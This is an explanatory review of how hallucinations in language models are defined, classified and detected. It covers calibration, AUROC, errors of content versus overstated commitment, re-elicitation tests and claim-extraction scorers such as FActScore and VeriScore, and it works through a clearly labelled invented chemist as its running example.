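# Hallucination detection in language models: false claims and claims stated too strongly

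## What is a hallucination, and what does it take to detect one?

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models that have been further trained to follow instructions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". In an example from the paper, OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers. It gave three different titles, then three different dates for his birthday, and all six answers were wrong.

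In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT's answer was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude's was the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none was an "I don't know" or a request for context.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, found that only 35% of the papers they audited reserve the term for confident errors. Under any definition, hallucinations are hard to detect because a false statement usually reads exactly like a true one. For example, an invented citation is as fluent as a real one (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026, *A practical risk framework for large language model use*). Detection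 therefore requires more than reading the answer carefully.

### How a model produces an answer

A model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Sharpton and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a thousand English words come to about 1,300 tokens. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

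A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token. At zero, it should always take the most probable one. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the choice above zero as a weighted random draw. Suppose a model has written "She completed her doctorate in", and the probabilities for the next token are 40% for 1921, 35% for 1922 and 25% for 1920 (treating each year as one token, for simplicity). Over a hundred runs, about forty answers will give 1921 and about sixty will give another year. All hundred sentences will have the same grammar and assured tone, and none will show how probable its year was.

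Setting the temperature to zero does not quite make a model's answers repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions can change the sum: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. On a shared server, the order depends on how many other requests the machine is handling at that moment. Variation between answers is useful for detecting hallucinations, though, because it recovers some of the information lost when a single answer is sampled.

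The process has no built-in step that compares the sentence with the world. Training on raw text does not add one because, as OpenAI notes, the statements in that text are not labeled true or false. Most assistants in use today can search the web, read documents and run code, which helps a good deal, but a model can still misread the page it has found. Sharpton and colleagues argue that tools end up "relocating the verification problem rather than dissolving it".

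### Claims, hedges, abstentions and detectors

A checker judges individual claims, which are statements within an answer that can each be true or false by themselves. A paragraph about a scientist may give her birthplace correctly but get her prizes wrong, and a single verdict on the whole paragraph would hide this.

A hedge is wording that weakens a claim, such as "possibly" or "I think". *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several kinds: modal verbs like "may" and "could", verbs like "suggest" and "appear" that stop short of asserting, and attributions such as "according to". A hedged answer still contains a claim to check, but an abstention doesn't, because the model declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know".

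Even careful raters can mistake an abstention for an error. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). They asked each question once in full and once with the key reference removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters labelled the 1,420 replies and agreed on correctness 92.5% of the time on a sample they both scored. Yet both had marked many replies as wrong that only asked which chief the user meant. A later review reclassified 247 replies, more than one in six, as abstentions. An error rate computed before that review would have counted requests for clarification as hallucinations.

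A detector is any procedure that scores an answer, or each claim in it, by how suspect it is. Some detectors compare claims with documents. Others ask the model the same question again and look for disagreement, and still others read the numbers inside the network while it runs. Whoever uses the detector picks a threshold and flags everything that scores above it. To test a detector, researchers need a set of answers they already know to be true or false.

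### Calibration, discrimination and AUROC

Many detectors use some measure of the model's confidence as their score, which can be good in two different ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence, so eight in ten answers given at 80% should be right. Discrimination is the score's ability to separate correct answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives an example of perfect calibration with no discrimination. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the wrong answers because they have the same score as the right ones.

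The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The following example uses ten answers, six right and four wrong, and three models that report confidence in different ways.

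| Confidence reported | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for all ten answers | Yes | 0.5 |
| 80% for five answers (four right), 40% for the other five (two right) | Yes | 0.71 |
| 20% for each right answer, 10% for each wrong one | No | 1.0 |

In the middle row, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The wrong answer has the lower confidence in 12 pairs, the same confidence in 10, and the higher confidence in 2. Counting each tie as half gives (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. The last row has the opposite failure to the constant 60%. Its percentages are badly wrong as probabilities, but flagging the answers marked 10% catches every error and no right answers.

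Real detectors often have an AUROC near 0.71. Yona and colleagues found that published results for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong, with almost perfectly calibrated confidence scores and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding the least confident answers also discards 52% of the correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it drops below 5% only at about 0.95 or higher. An AUROC of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that the problem is 80% solved, though the exact losses depend on the spread of scores assumed in the simulation.

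AUROC also doesn't account for how common errors are. A detector might flag 80% of wrong claims and 20% of right ones. If half of all claims are wrong, four in five of its flags are justified. If only 50 claims in 1,000 are wrong, the same detector catches 40 of them and raises 190 false alarms, so about one flag in six is justified.

### Errors of content and errors of commitment

An answer can be wrong in its content or in how strongly it is worded. An error of content is a claim that is false or that the given source does not support. An error of commitment is a claim, true or false, stated more strongly or more weakly than its basis warrants.

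These two labels are not standard, and searching for them will turn up other meanings. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, use "commitment" for the step at which a model emits its answer. Their "commitment failures" are wrong answers given even though the model had put substantial probability on the right one, which is unrelated to hedging. The distinction itself has several names. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) uses "overclaim" for statements that exaggerate the scope, exclusivity or certainty of a finding. Belem and colleagues write of "certainty distortion", and treat expressed certainty as separate from whether a claim is true. According to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), the usual evaluation checks only whether a response is accurate, so a confident mistake and a suitably tentative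 one get the same score.

A claim can be stated too strongly without being false. Belem and colleagues give the example of a radiology report that describes extra empty space behind the breastbone and lists chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as one of several possible explanations. A model's paraphrase dropped the hedge and attributed the space to COPD. The patient may well have COPD, which would make the paraphrase true, but it is still stronger than the radiologist's finding allowed, and a clinician could start treatment because of it.

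Medicine also has examples of the reverse case. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, compiled a large set of clinical claims, each graded for the evidence behind it. Of these, 396 are false despite a high grade. Nearly all describe practices that were standard until a randomised trial overturned them. A doctor who stated one of these claims firmly before the trial was wrong about the content but hardly overcommitted to it. The claims were compiled automatically, and the grades reflect how strong the evidence appeared before the reversal, so the figure is evidence that such cases exist but a poor guide to how common they are. A false claim with a fitting hedge is also an error of content alone, though whether to call it a hallucination is disputed.

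Claims are often both false and stated too strongly. The chatbot that gave three dissertation titles was wrong each time, and the disagreement among its answers shows that it had little basis for its firm tone. A claim can also be true but stated far too weakly, as in "Paris may possibly be the capital of France."

### What to judge strength against

To call a claim too strong is to compare it with something, and researchers use at least four different standards.

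The model's own confidence is one. Yona and colleagues estimate it by asking the same question k times and counting contradictions:

intrinsic confidence in a claim = 1 − (repeated answers that contradict it) / k

If 12 of 20 repeated answers contradict a claim, the model's intrinsic confidence in it is 0.4, the share that don't contradict it. This is then compared with decisiveness, the probability that a reader would give the claim of being true, judging only by its wording. A flat statement might score 0.95, which is much more confidence than the repeated answers support. The comparison doesn't check whether the claim is true, so a model can pass it while being wrong.

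Another standard is how often answers with the same wording are right. If hedges are informative, hedged answers should be wrong more often than unhedged ones. Among the answers that Sadi and colleagues collected, 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. But 75.3% of all wrong answers had no hedge, and using the wording to detect errors gave an AUROC of 0.56, only slightly better than chance. The error rates reflect hard conditions, since half of the questions had a piece missing and the models ran with little or no reasoning.

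When a model summarises or rewrites a document, the natural standard is the source text. The new version should state claims as strongly as the source does, but no more strongly. The radiology paraphrase fails this standard, as do many summaries of research. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Onweller et al., 2026) cites a 2025 study by Peters and Chin-Yee of about 4,900 summaries, in which those written by language models were nearly five times as likely as human ones to generalise beyond the source.

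The most demanding standard is the available evidence, whether or not any one document or model reflects it. In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Li (2026) argues that evidence supports claims only up to a certain strength. For example, a program's prediction of a molecule's structure justifies saying that the prediction supports a candidate, but not that experiments have proved what the molecule does. When the evidence falls short, a writer can gather more of it, weaken the claim or narrow the range of cases it covers. Applying this standard takes expertise that the other three do not need, because someone has to grade the evidence.

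The same sentence can be overstated by one standard but not by another. A summary that copies the tone of an overexcited press release is faithful to its source but too strong for the evidence. A false claim that a model repeats every time matches the model's own confidence, but it is still too strong if the model has a poor record of being right. A judgment that a claim is overstated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the standard.

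### Five claims about an invented chemist

We can compare detection methods on one small invented example. Suppose someone asks a model for a short life of the chemist Edda Korvath, who never existed, and the model answers: "Edda Korvath was born in Graz. She completed her doctorate in 1921 and won the Aldermark Medal in 1934. Her supervisor was possibly Jonas Wrede. She was the first to isolate solvarine." The third column gives the facts we assume for this example. The last column comes from asking the model the same question 20 more times.

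| | Claim in the answer | Stipulated fact | Truth | Wording | Repeated answers with the same claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She was born in Graz | Born in Graz | True | Firm | 20 of 20 |
| 2 | She completed her doctorate in 1921 | Completed in 1921 | True | Firm | 8 of 20 |
| 3 | She won the Aldermark Medal in 1934 | Won it in 1938 | False | Firm | 6 of 20 |
| 4 | Her supervisor was possibly Jonas Wrede | Supervisor was Lena Hask | False | Hedged | 6 of 20 |
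| 5 | She was the first to isolate solvarine | A colleague, Pavel Orsk, isolated it first | False | Firm | 20 of 20 |

Someone who sees only the wording and the repeats cannot tell claims 1 and 5 apart, although one is true and the other is false. Claims 3 and 4 are both false and equally unstable, but differ in their hedging. Claim 2 is included because a model can give the right year by chance.

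We count a repeated answer as containing a claim if it gives the same content, whatever the wording, so "Wrede supervised her" counts towards claim 4. We also assume that every repeated answer makes a definite claim on all five points, so an answer without a given claim contradicts it. The model's intrinsic confidence, by the formula above, is then 1.0 for claims 1 and 5, 0.4 for claim 2, and 0.3 for claims 3 and 4.

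## What kinds of hallucination have researchers told apart?

Most classifications of hallucination sort errors in what a claim says. They differ in what they compare the claim with and in how many types of error they distinguish. Claims worded too strongly usually appear, if at all, as one type in a longer list. A smaller group of classifications sorts errors by how the model responds when asked the same question again, regardless of what the claim is about.

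### Contradicting a source or adding to it

An early distinction comes from tasks such as summarising, where the model works from a document. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the document, while an extrinsic hallucination adds something that the document neither supports nor contradicts. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) gives an intrinsic example in which the source states that Einstein was born in Ulm and the model writes Berlin. An example in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) fits the extrinsic type. A news item reports that a Dr. Kim has published a paper on quantum computing, and the model writes "Dr. Kim from South Korea" in its summary, though the item never mentions a country.

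An extrinsic hallucination can be true, since Dr. Kim may well be South Korean. Huang and colleagues define the term in two ways that treat such cases differently. Under one definition, any addition that can't be verified against the source counts. The other also allows verification against "external knowledge bases", so an addition that an encyclopedia confirms is not a hallucination.

Both categories are defined by a claim's content, so neither clearly fits the radiology paraphrase that turned a possible cause into a definite one. The paraphrase doesn't contradict the report, which makes it extrinsic by elimination. It therefore gets the same label as Dr. Kim's nationality, even though the model added only certainty.

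### Factuality and faithfulness

Chatbots often answer without a source document, so Huang and colleagues proposed a broader division. A factuality hallucination is a claim that contradicts real-world facts or can't be verified against them. Their examples are the claims that Edison invented the first practical telephone and that the Eiffel Tower caused the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed.

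A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's input or from the rest of the answer. For example, a document places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region, but the model's summary places it in "the mountain ranges of central Africa". In another example, the user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital is Paris. In a third, the model correctly reaches 2x = 8 but concludes that x = 3. Only the Nile error violates source faithfulness, which is agreement with the document a text is supposed to be based on. The Paris answer ignores the instruction to translate, but it is true and contradicts no document. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) puts ignored instructions in a separate class, which seems cleaner.

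A claim can be faithful to its source but false, or true but unfaithful to its source. Belikova and Rykov (2026) state in *Mycelium* that evidence can support a claim, contradict it or leave it undetermined, and that the verdict depends on which evidence the checker uses. Suppose the user had pasted in an obituary of Edda Korvath, the invented chemist. It wrongly dates her medal to 1934, correctly names Lena Hask as her supervisor, and leaves out her birthplace.

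| Claim in the answer | Compared with the obituary | Compared with the facts |
|---|---|---|
| She was born in Graz | Undetermined (extrinsic) | True |
| She won the Aldermark Medal in 1934 | Supported | False |
| Her supervisor was possibly Jonas Wrede | Contradicted (intrinsic) | False |

A checker that had only the obituary would question the true birthplace and accept the false date. These verdicts depend only on content, so the "possibly" before Wrede's name doesn't affect them.

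### Finer lists

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, divide factuality hallucinations into six types.

| Type | Example from a model's answer | What is wrong | Sorts by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity error | The Nokia 3510 was announced in October 2002 | It was March 2002 | Content |
| Relation error | The human body has more calcium than oxygen | The order is reversed | Content |
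| Incompleteness | Eight book titles | The user asked for ten | Content |
| Outdatedness | France won the 2022 World Cup | France won in 2018 | Content |
| Unverifiability | A book called *Cognitive Foundations of Social Behavior* | No source mentions it | Content |
| Overclaim | The only way to lose weight is to exercise | It goes beyond what is known | Commitment and content |

Some of these labels depend on the date. Li and colleagues also list "Donald Trump" as an outdated answer to the question of who is president of the United States. The label was right when the paper appeared in January 2024, but the answer has been correct again since January 2025.

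How an error is classified can also depend on the rule for applying the types. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, call something an entity error if swapping one entity would make the sentence true. By that rule, the claim that Korvath was the first to isolate solvarine is an entity error, because replacing her name with Pavel Orsk's makes it true. Li and colleagues might reasonably call it a relation error, because they include mistakes about chronological order in that type. Belikova and Rykov compared the types in many benchmarks (standard test sets) and found that they correspond only loosely, with one benchmark's type often overlapping several in another.

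A study can also define a type of hallucination but leave it out of the count. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 extract the factual statements from each answer and mark them true, false or unknown. In their experiments, they counted only those marked false as hallucinations. If GPT-4 marks a statement about an invented book as unknown, the hallucination rate therefore doesn't change. A missing book title doesn't change it either, because there is no statement to extract.

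Mishra and colleagues measured how common each of their types was. Two student annotators labelled each of 600 answers from ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models, all now several generations old. Entity errors, such as a wrong birth date for the footballer Lionel Messi, made up 48.3% of the errors. Sentences that were wrong as a whole ("Messi was never captain for Argentina") made up 18.1%, and inventions such as his "famous airplane kick" made up 14.1%. The type of error affects how an editor can fix it and how much work it takes to check. An editor can correct a wrong date but has to delete the airplane kick. One reference work is enough to check a birth date, but establishing that something doesn't exist requires searching several.

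Finer types are harder to label consistently. The annotators agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error, but only 60.3% on its exact type. The labels also depend on the labeler's expertise. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) worked with scientists on 68 questions and answers and identified 20 error patterns in seven categories. One answer described the trial run of a microphone array. A model developer noted that it lacked detail, but a scientist who knew the project saw that it got the sequence of tests wrong.

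### Where the lists deal with strength

Overclaim is the one type in Li and colleagues' list that concerns a claim's strength, and it does so only partly. "Exercise can help you lose weight" is a reasonable claim, but adding "the only way" makes it both too strong and false, so the example is an error of both commitment and content. Their other main example, about a protein in the pancreas, begins with a hedge, "A study suggested", which implies that the label is more about how much a claim covers than how certain it sounds.

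Huang and colleagues classify overclaims as a type of fabrication and describe them as lacking "universal validity due to subjective biases". Their example is the claim that the Eiffel Tower is widely recognised as the start of the green architecture movement. The nearest type in the list by Mishra and colleagues is "subjective", which covers opinions stated as fact, such as "Lionel Messi is the best soccer player in the world". "Many people consider Messi the best" would be acceptable. Subjective statements accounted for 6% to 10% of errors, depending on the model.

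Among the taxonomies that Belikova and Rykov compare, TofuEval, a benchmark of dialogue summaries, comes closest to treating the strength of a claim separately. It has one type for opinions stated as fact and another for errors of tense or modality, such as turning "we might close the office" into "the office will close". A modality error could in principle also make a claim too weak. Apart from that type, the taxonomies have no category for understatement, so "Paris may possibly be the capital of France" would pass as correct.

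More recent lists have mostly added detail about content. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a corpus of Arabic answers, has five broad types and 22 narrow ones, and it labels individual phrases because a single answer can combine a wrong name with an invented source. *HAD* (2025) separates errors by cause into "factual recall" errors, where the model fails to retrieve a fact, and "factual inference" errors, where it misinterprets or confuses facts. A wrong date looks the same whichever cause produced it, so researchers have to examine the model to learn more about the cause.

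### Sorting errors by the model's behaviour

Anh-Hoang and colleagues vary the prompt and the model separately. Their "prompt sensitivity" is the average distance between a model's hallucination rate on each prompt style and its mean rate over all of them:

prompt sensitivity = (1/n) × Σ |rate on prompt i − mean rate|

If the rates on three prompt styles are 10%, 20% and 30%, the mean is 20% and the sensitivity is (0.10 + 0 + 0.10) / 3, or about 0.067. "Model variability" applies the same calculation to different models given the same prompt. High sensitivity suggests that the prompt is causing the hallucinations, and high variability suggests that the model is. Anh-Hoang and colleagues set the boundary between high and low at the median of the models they tested, which was 0.079 for prompt sensitivity. A median cutoff puts about half of any group of models on each side, however sensitive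 they all are. Both measures are averages, so neither can classify a single false claim.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Bold Claims or Self-Doubt?*, classify individual errors. They ask a model the same question repeatedly and label its "belief state" as confident or uncertain based on how often it repeats an answer. A wrong answer given in the confident state is an "overconfident hallucination", and one given in the uncertain state is an "unaware hallucination". They then train a classifier to predict the type from the numbers inside the network, which would make the repeated questioning unnecessary.

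The names "overconfident" and "unaware" are easy to misread because the split ignores wording. Korvath's claim to solvarine, which appears in 20 of 20 repeated answers, would be overconfident. The medal date and the supervisor, which appear in 6 of 20 each, would presumably both be unaware, although the date is stated firmly and the supervisor is hedged. The firm wording of the solvarine claim matches the model's intrinsic confidence of 1.0, but the medal date is stated just as firmly with an intrinsic confidence of only 0.3. Judged against the model's own confidence, the "unaware" medal date is therefore a clearer error of commitment than the "overconfident" solvarine claim.

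### How other papers treat uncertainty

Kim and colleagues again consider how claims are worded, which their audit found other researchers had rarely done. They examined 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these papers, 40% count any factual error as hallucination, 35% define it as confident or plausible error, 21% as output that is unfaithful to a source, and 4% as output that contradicts itself.

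They also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. Of these, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 reported doing so in their own work. The sample is small. The audit also uses "uncertainty" for both hedged answers and statistical estimates of a model's uncertainty, so it isn't clear how many of the 23 meant the narrower claim that a hedged error is not a hallucination.

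Nineteen of the 24 also chose the difference between lacking a fact and misapplying it as important, more than chose any other distinction. Few papers test for it. The audit classified 48 of the 91 papers as concluding that fixing errors takes new knowledge, at least in part. For 41 of those 48, it records no test of whether rephrasing the question would have helped, though the 41 include papers where the test did not apply.

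### The re-elicitation test

Kim and colleagues propose such a test. It repeats a question that the model gets wrong, with different phrasing, instructions or sampling settings but no added hints. If the right answer ever appears, they treat the knowledge as accessible.

In their notation, c₀ is the original prompt for a question Q, V(Q) is the set of variants, and r(c) is the model's reply under condition c. If r(c₀) is correct, there is no error to classify. Otherwise the question gets one of three labels, with c ranging over c₀ and everything in V(Q):

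- Semantic illusion: r(c) is correct for at least one c.
- Expressed uncertainty: r(c) is correct for no c, and expresses uncertainty for at least one.
- Confabulation: for every c, r(c) is wrong and expresses no uncertainty.

Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know it was Noah's ark. "Confabulation" is a clinical term for the false accounts some patients give to fill gaps in memory.

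Some imagined replies to the question of when Edda Korvath won the Aldermark Medal (in 1938) show how the rules work.

| Reply to the original prompt | Replies to ten variants | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 1934 every time | Confabulation |
| 1934 | Ten different years, none of them 1938 | Confabulation |
| 1934 | 1938 once, 1934 nine times | Semantic illusion |
| 1934 | "I don't know" once, 1934 nine times | Expressed uncertainty |
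| "I don't know" | 1938 once, "I don't know" nine times | Semantic illusion |

In the last two cases, the formal rules conflict with the paper's own description of a hallucination as a confident incorrect response. A user who reads a firm, false "1934" has met a hallucination by any ordinary standard, but the question doesn't count as one under the rules if the model answers "I don't know" to even one other phrasing. In the other case, the user reads "I don't know" and receives no false claim, yet the question counts as a hallucination. This happens because the label applies to a question and a model, while the user sees only one reply.

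The share of wrong answers given each label also depends heavily on the instructions. With three instructions that asked only for a short answer, 36% of the wrongly answered questions were labelled confabulations, 62% semantic illusions and 2% expressed uncertainty. When Kim and colleagues added a fourth instruction, which invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions were almost unchanged at 64%.

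The scheme is also unclear about hedges. The main text counts "I am not sure but maybe ..." as expressed uncertainty, but the formal appendix requires an explicit refusal or a stated confidence of zero. "Possibly Jonas Wrede" might qualify under the looser wording but would fail the stricter one. Under either wording, the scheme doesn't assess whether a hedge is strong enough, and it has no category for true claims that are overstated.

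### How many paraphrases, and what about luck?

For labelling, Kim and colleagues recommend about ten paraphrases, with the model always picking its most probable token or sampling at a low temperature. They started with 30 paraphrases per question and checked how many were needed to give similar labels. At around ten, agreement with the full set reached a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. They advise researchers to publish how agreement changes with the number of paraphrases in their own data, and to treat the confabulation rate as an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge, since another paraphrase could always bring out a right answer but can't undo one already seen.

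Stable labels can still be wrong about knowledge, though, because one correct reply is enough and a guesser gets many tries. Suppose a model has picked up only that Korvath won her medal in the 1930s, and names a year from that decade at random. Each guess is right with probability 0.1. The chance of at least one right answer in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − 0.1)ⁿ

which is 65% for ten tries and 96% for thirty. The model doesn't know the year in any useful sense, but the test would probably classify the error as a semantic illusion and the knowledge as accessible.

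This could easily have happened in the reported results. Among questions labelled as semantic illusions, the median share of paraphrases that produced the right answer was 0.17 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B, two fairly small open-weight models. That is about five and four paraphrases out of thirty, not far above the imaginary guesser's score. The opposite mistake is possible too. If each try has a 0.13 probability of success, ten independent tries will all fail about a quarter of the time.

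Kim and colleagues checked whether the paraphrases hinted at the correct answer, and found that on average they hardly changed the probability the model assigned to it. This is good evidence against hints, but it doesn't show whether the model was right by luck. Comparing how often the model gives the right answer and each wrong one would help more. Five replies of "1938" are much stronger evidence that the model knows the answer if no other year comes up more than twice than if "1934" comes up twenty times. A researcher could also report the success rate next to the label, so that one correct reply in thirty doesn't look the same as twenty.

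The labels seem to reflect a real difference, since Kim and colleagues found that existing methods corrected semantic illusions much more easily than confabulations. They describe the labels as diagnostics rather than properties of the model. One correct paraphrase is not enough evidence to conclude that the model has the correct information but misapplied it.

### Two senses of "confabulation"

Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for errors that persist through every rephrasing. Yarin Gal, one of that paper's authors, also worked on an earlier paper that uses the word in nearly the opposite sense. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use it for wrong answers that are arbitrary, so that asking the same question again may well produce a different one.

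The model credits Korvath with solvarine in 20 out of 20 answers. Farquhar and colleagues would not call this error a confabulation, because the answer doesn't vary. Kim and colleagues would, provided that no variant of the question leads the model to mention Pavel Orsk or admit doubt. The medal date varies from answer to answer, so it is a confabulation in Farquhar's sense. In Kim's sense, it is a semantic illusion if the model ever gives the correct year, 1938. If the model keeps giving different wrong years without expressing doubt, the error is a confabulation in both senses.

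This difference affects which hallucinations a detector can find. Cherif describes semantic entropy, a measure of how widely repeated answers spread over different meanings, as a way of detecting confabulations. That makes sense for answers that vary. But the solvarine claim has the same meaning every time, so semantic entropy would rate it as least suspicious.

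## How is a long answer split into claims that can be checked?

Long answers usually mix true and false claims, often within one sentence. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write short biographies and found about 35 facts in an average response of eight sentences. In 40% of the sentences, Wikipedia supported some facts but not others. To check such an answer, software first has to split it into single claims. The program that does this, called the extractor, is normally a language model with a long prompt.

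Extraction and scoring usually follow these steps, though some methods combine several of them in one prompt:

1. Split the answer into sentences.
2. Select the sentences, or parts of sentences, that someone could check. Advice, greetings and opinions drop out here.
3. Make each sentence understandable by itself. "She completed her doctorate in 1921" becomes "Edda Korvath completed her doctorate in 1921".
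4. Break each sentence into single claims.
5. Check each claim against a source, and compute the share that the source supports.

The checker usually sees only the finished list, so it can't notice a claim that the extractor left out or reworded.

### How the splitting changes the score

The score that Min and colleagues introduced is a simple proportion:

score of an answer = claims that the source supports / all claims in the answer

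A model's score is the average over its answers, excluding prompts it declined to answer. Every claim counts equally, whether it concerns a person's nationality or a minor film role.

Suppose we score the answer about Korvath against a reference work that contains all the facts we stipulated. For now, we ignore the "possibly" before Jonas Wrede's name.

| How we split the answer | Claims | Supported | Score |
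|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| The five claims from the original table | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Those five, plus "She completed a doctorate", "She won the Aldermark Medal" and "She had a supervisor" | 8 | 5 | 62.5% |
| Those eight, plus "Graz is a place" and "The Aldermark Medal is a medal" | 10 | 7 | 70% |

The answer is the same in every row, but splitting it into smaller claims raises its score because a false claim often has true parts. Korvath did win the medal, for example, but in a different year. Splitting can also lower a score. If the medal were invented, its name, year and place could become three false claims instead of one.

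The extraction prompt in *FActScore* encourages this kind of nesting. One of its eight worked examples turns a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into "Collins became an astronaut" and four longer versions, ending with "one of the third group of astronauts selected by NASA in 1963". If only the year were wrong, four of the five claims would still pass. When human editors revised the extractor's output, they split facts in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.

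### From FActScore to VeriScore

Min and colleagues tested three systems on biographies of 183 people, using Wikipedia as the source. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. All three systems are long out of date, but the method is still used. Its extractor didn't replace pronouns with names, which did little harm because the checker already had the right person's Wikipedia page.

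When a checker searches the whole web, each claim has to name who or what it is about. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Jerry Wei and colleagues released in 2024, therefore added a step that replaces vague references with names. It also added a step that removes irrelevant claims. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) ran SAFE's extraction on five texts and found that the relevance step removed 11% of 211 claims, and that more than half of the removed claims were relevant.

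Song and colleagues also found that SAFE extracted trivia such as "3.2 is a number", and four overlapping claims about one museum, the simplest being "Longwood House is a place". Their own method, VeriScore, extracts only claims that someone could verify, each describing one event or state with the time, place and other details it needs. It works through an answer one sentence at a time, with up to three earlier sentences and one later sentence as context. In 360 comparisons, three annotators preferred VeriScore's list 93% of the time. However, they were told to prefer lists with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce.

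SAFE and VeriScore also deal with omissions, which the original score ignores. An answer consisting only of "Edda Korvath was born in Graz" would score 100%. Both methods therefore combine precision (the share of claims supported) with recall, using a target number of claims K:

precision P = supported claims / all claims

recall R = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

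With K set to 5, the one-claim answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, so its F1@K is 0.33. The original five-claim answer gets 0.40 despite its three errors. However, padding can still raise the score even when recall is included, and the ten-claim version in the table gets 0.82.

The result also depends heavily on K. According to *HalluLens* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 on LongFact with K at 64 but 66.4 with K at 178. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims extracted from all models' responses in a subject area. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore as its main measure, describes K as the median number of *supported* claims, which is lower when models make many errors. Answers can also lose points for being short. On questions that mostly needed brief replies, 74.7% of GPT-4o's claims were supported, compared with 72.7% of Claude 3 Haiku's, but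 GPT-4o had the lower F1@K because it averaged 3.4 claims per answer and K was 4.

### Claimify

An extractor can also misread an ambiguous sentence. If an answer says AI has led to progress in renewable energy and sustainable farming "at Company A and Company B", it may mean that both companies did both things, or that each did one. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduces Claimify, an extractor that looks for such ambiguities. It first selects the verifiable content of a sentence, then checks whether readers would probably agree on one meaning. If not, it discards the whole sentence, even if parts of it are clear. Otherwise, it breaks the sentence into claims and puts inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

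They compared Claimify with three other extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, running all four on GPT-4o. One of the three, DnD, splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt. In the table, one text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is.

| Extractor | Claims | Claims entailed by the answer | Verifiable details captured | Unverifiable details kept out | Verdicts that change when missing context is restored |
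|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 11.5% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 13.0% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 12.5% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 11.9% |

DnD produced nearly four times as many claims as VeriScore. VeriScore's claims were almost always faithful to the answer, but it missed 44% of the verifiable details, so a checker could not find errors in them. DnD missed few verifiable details but included about four in five of the unverifiable ones.

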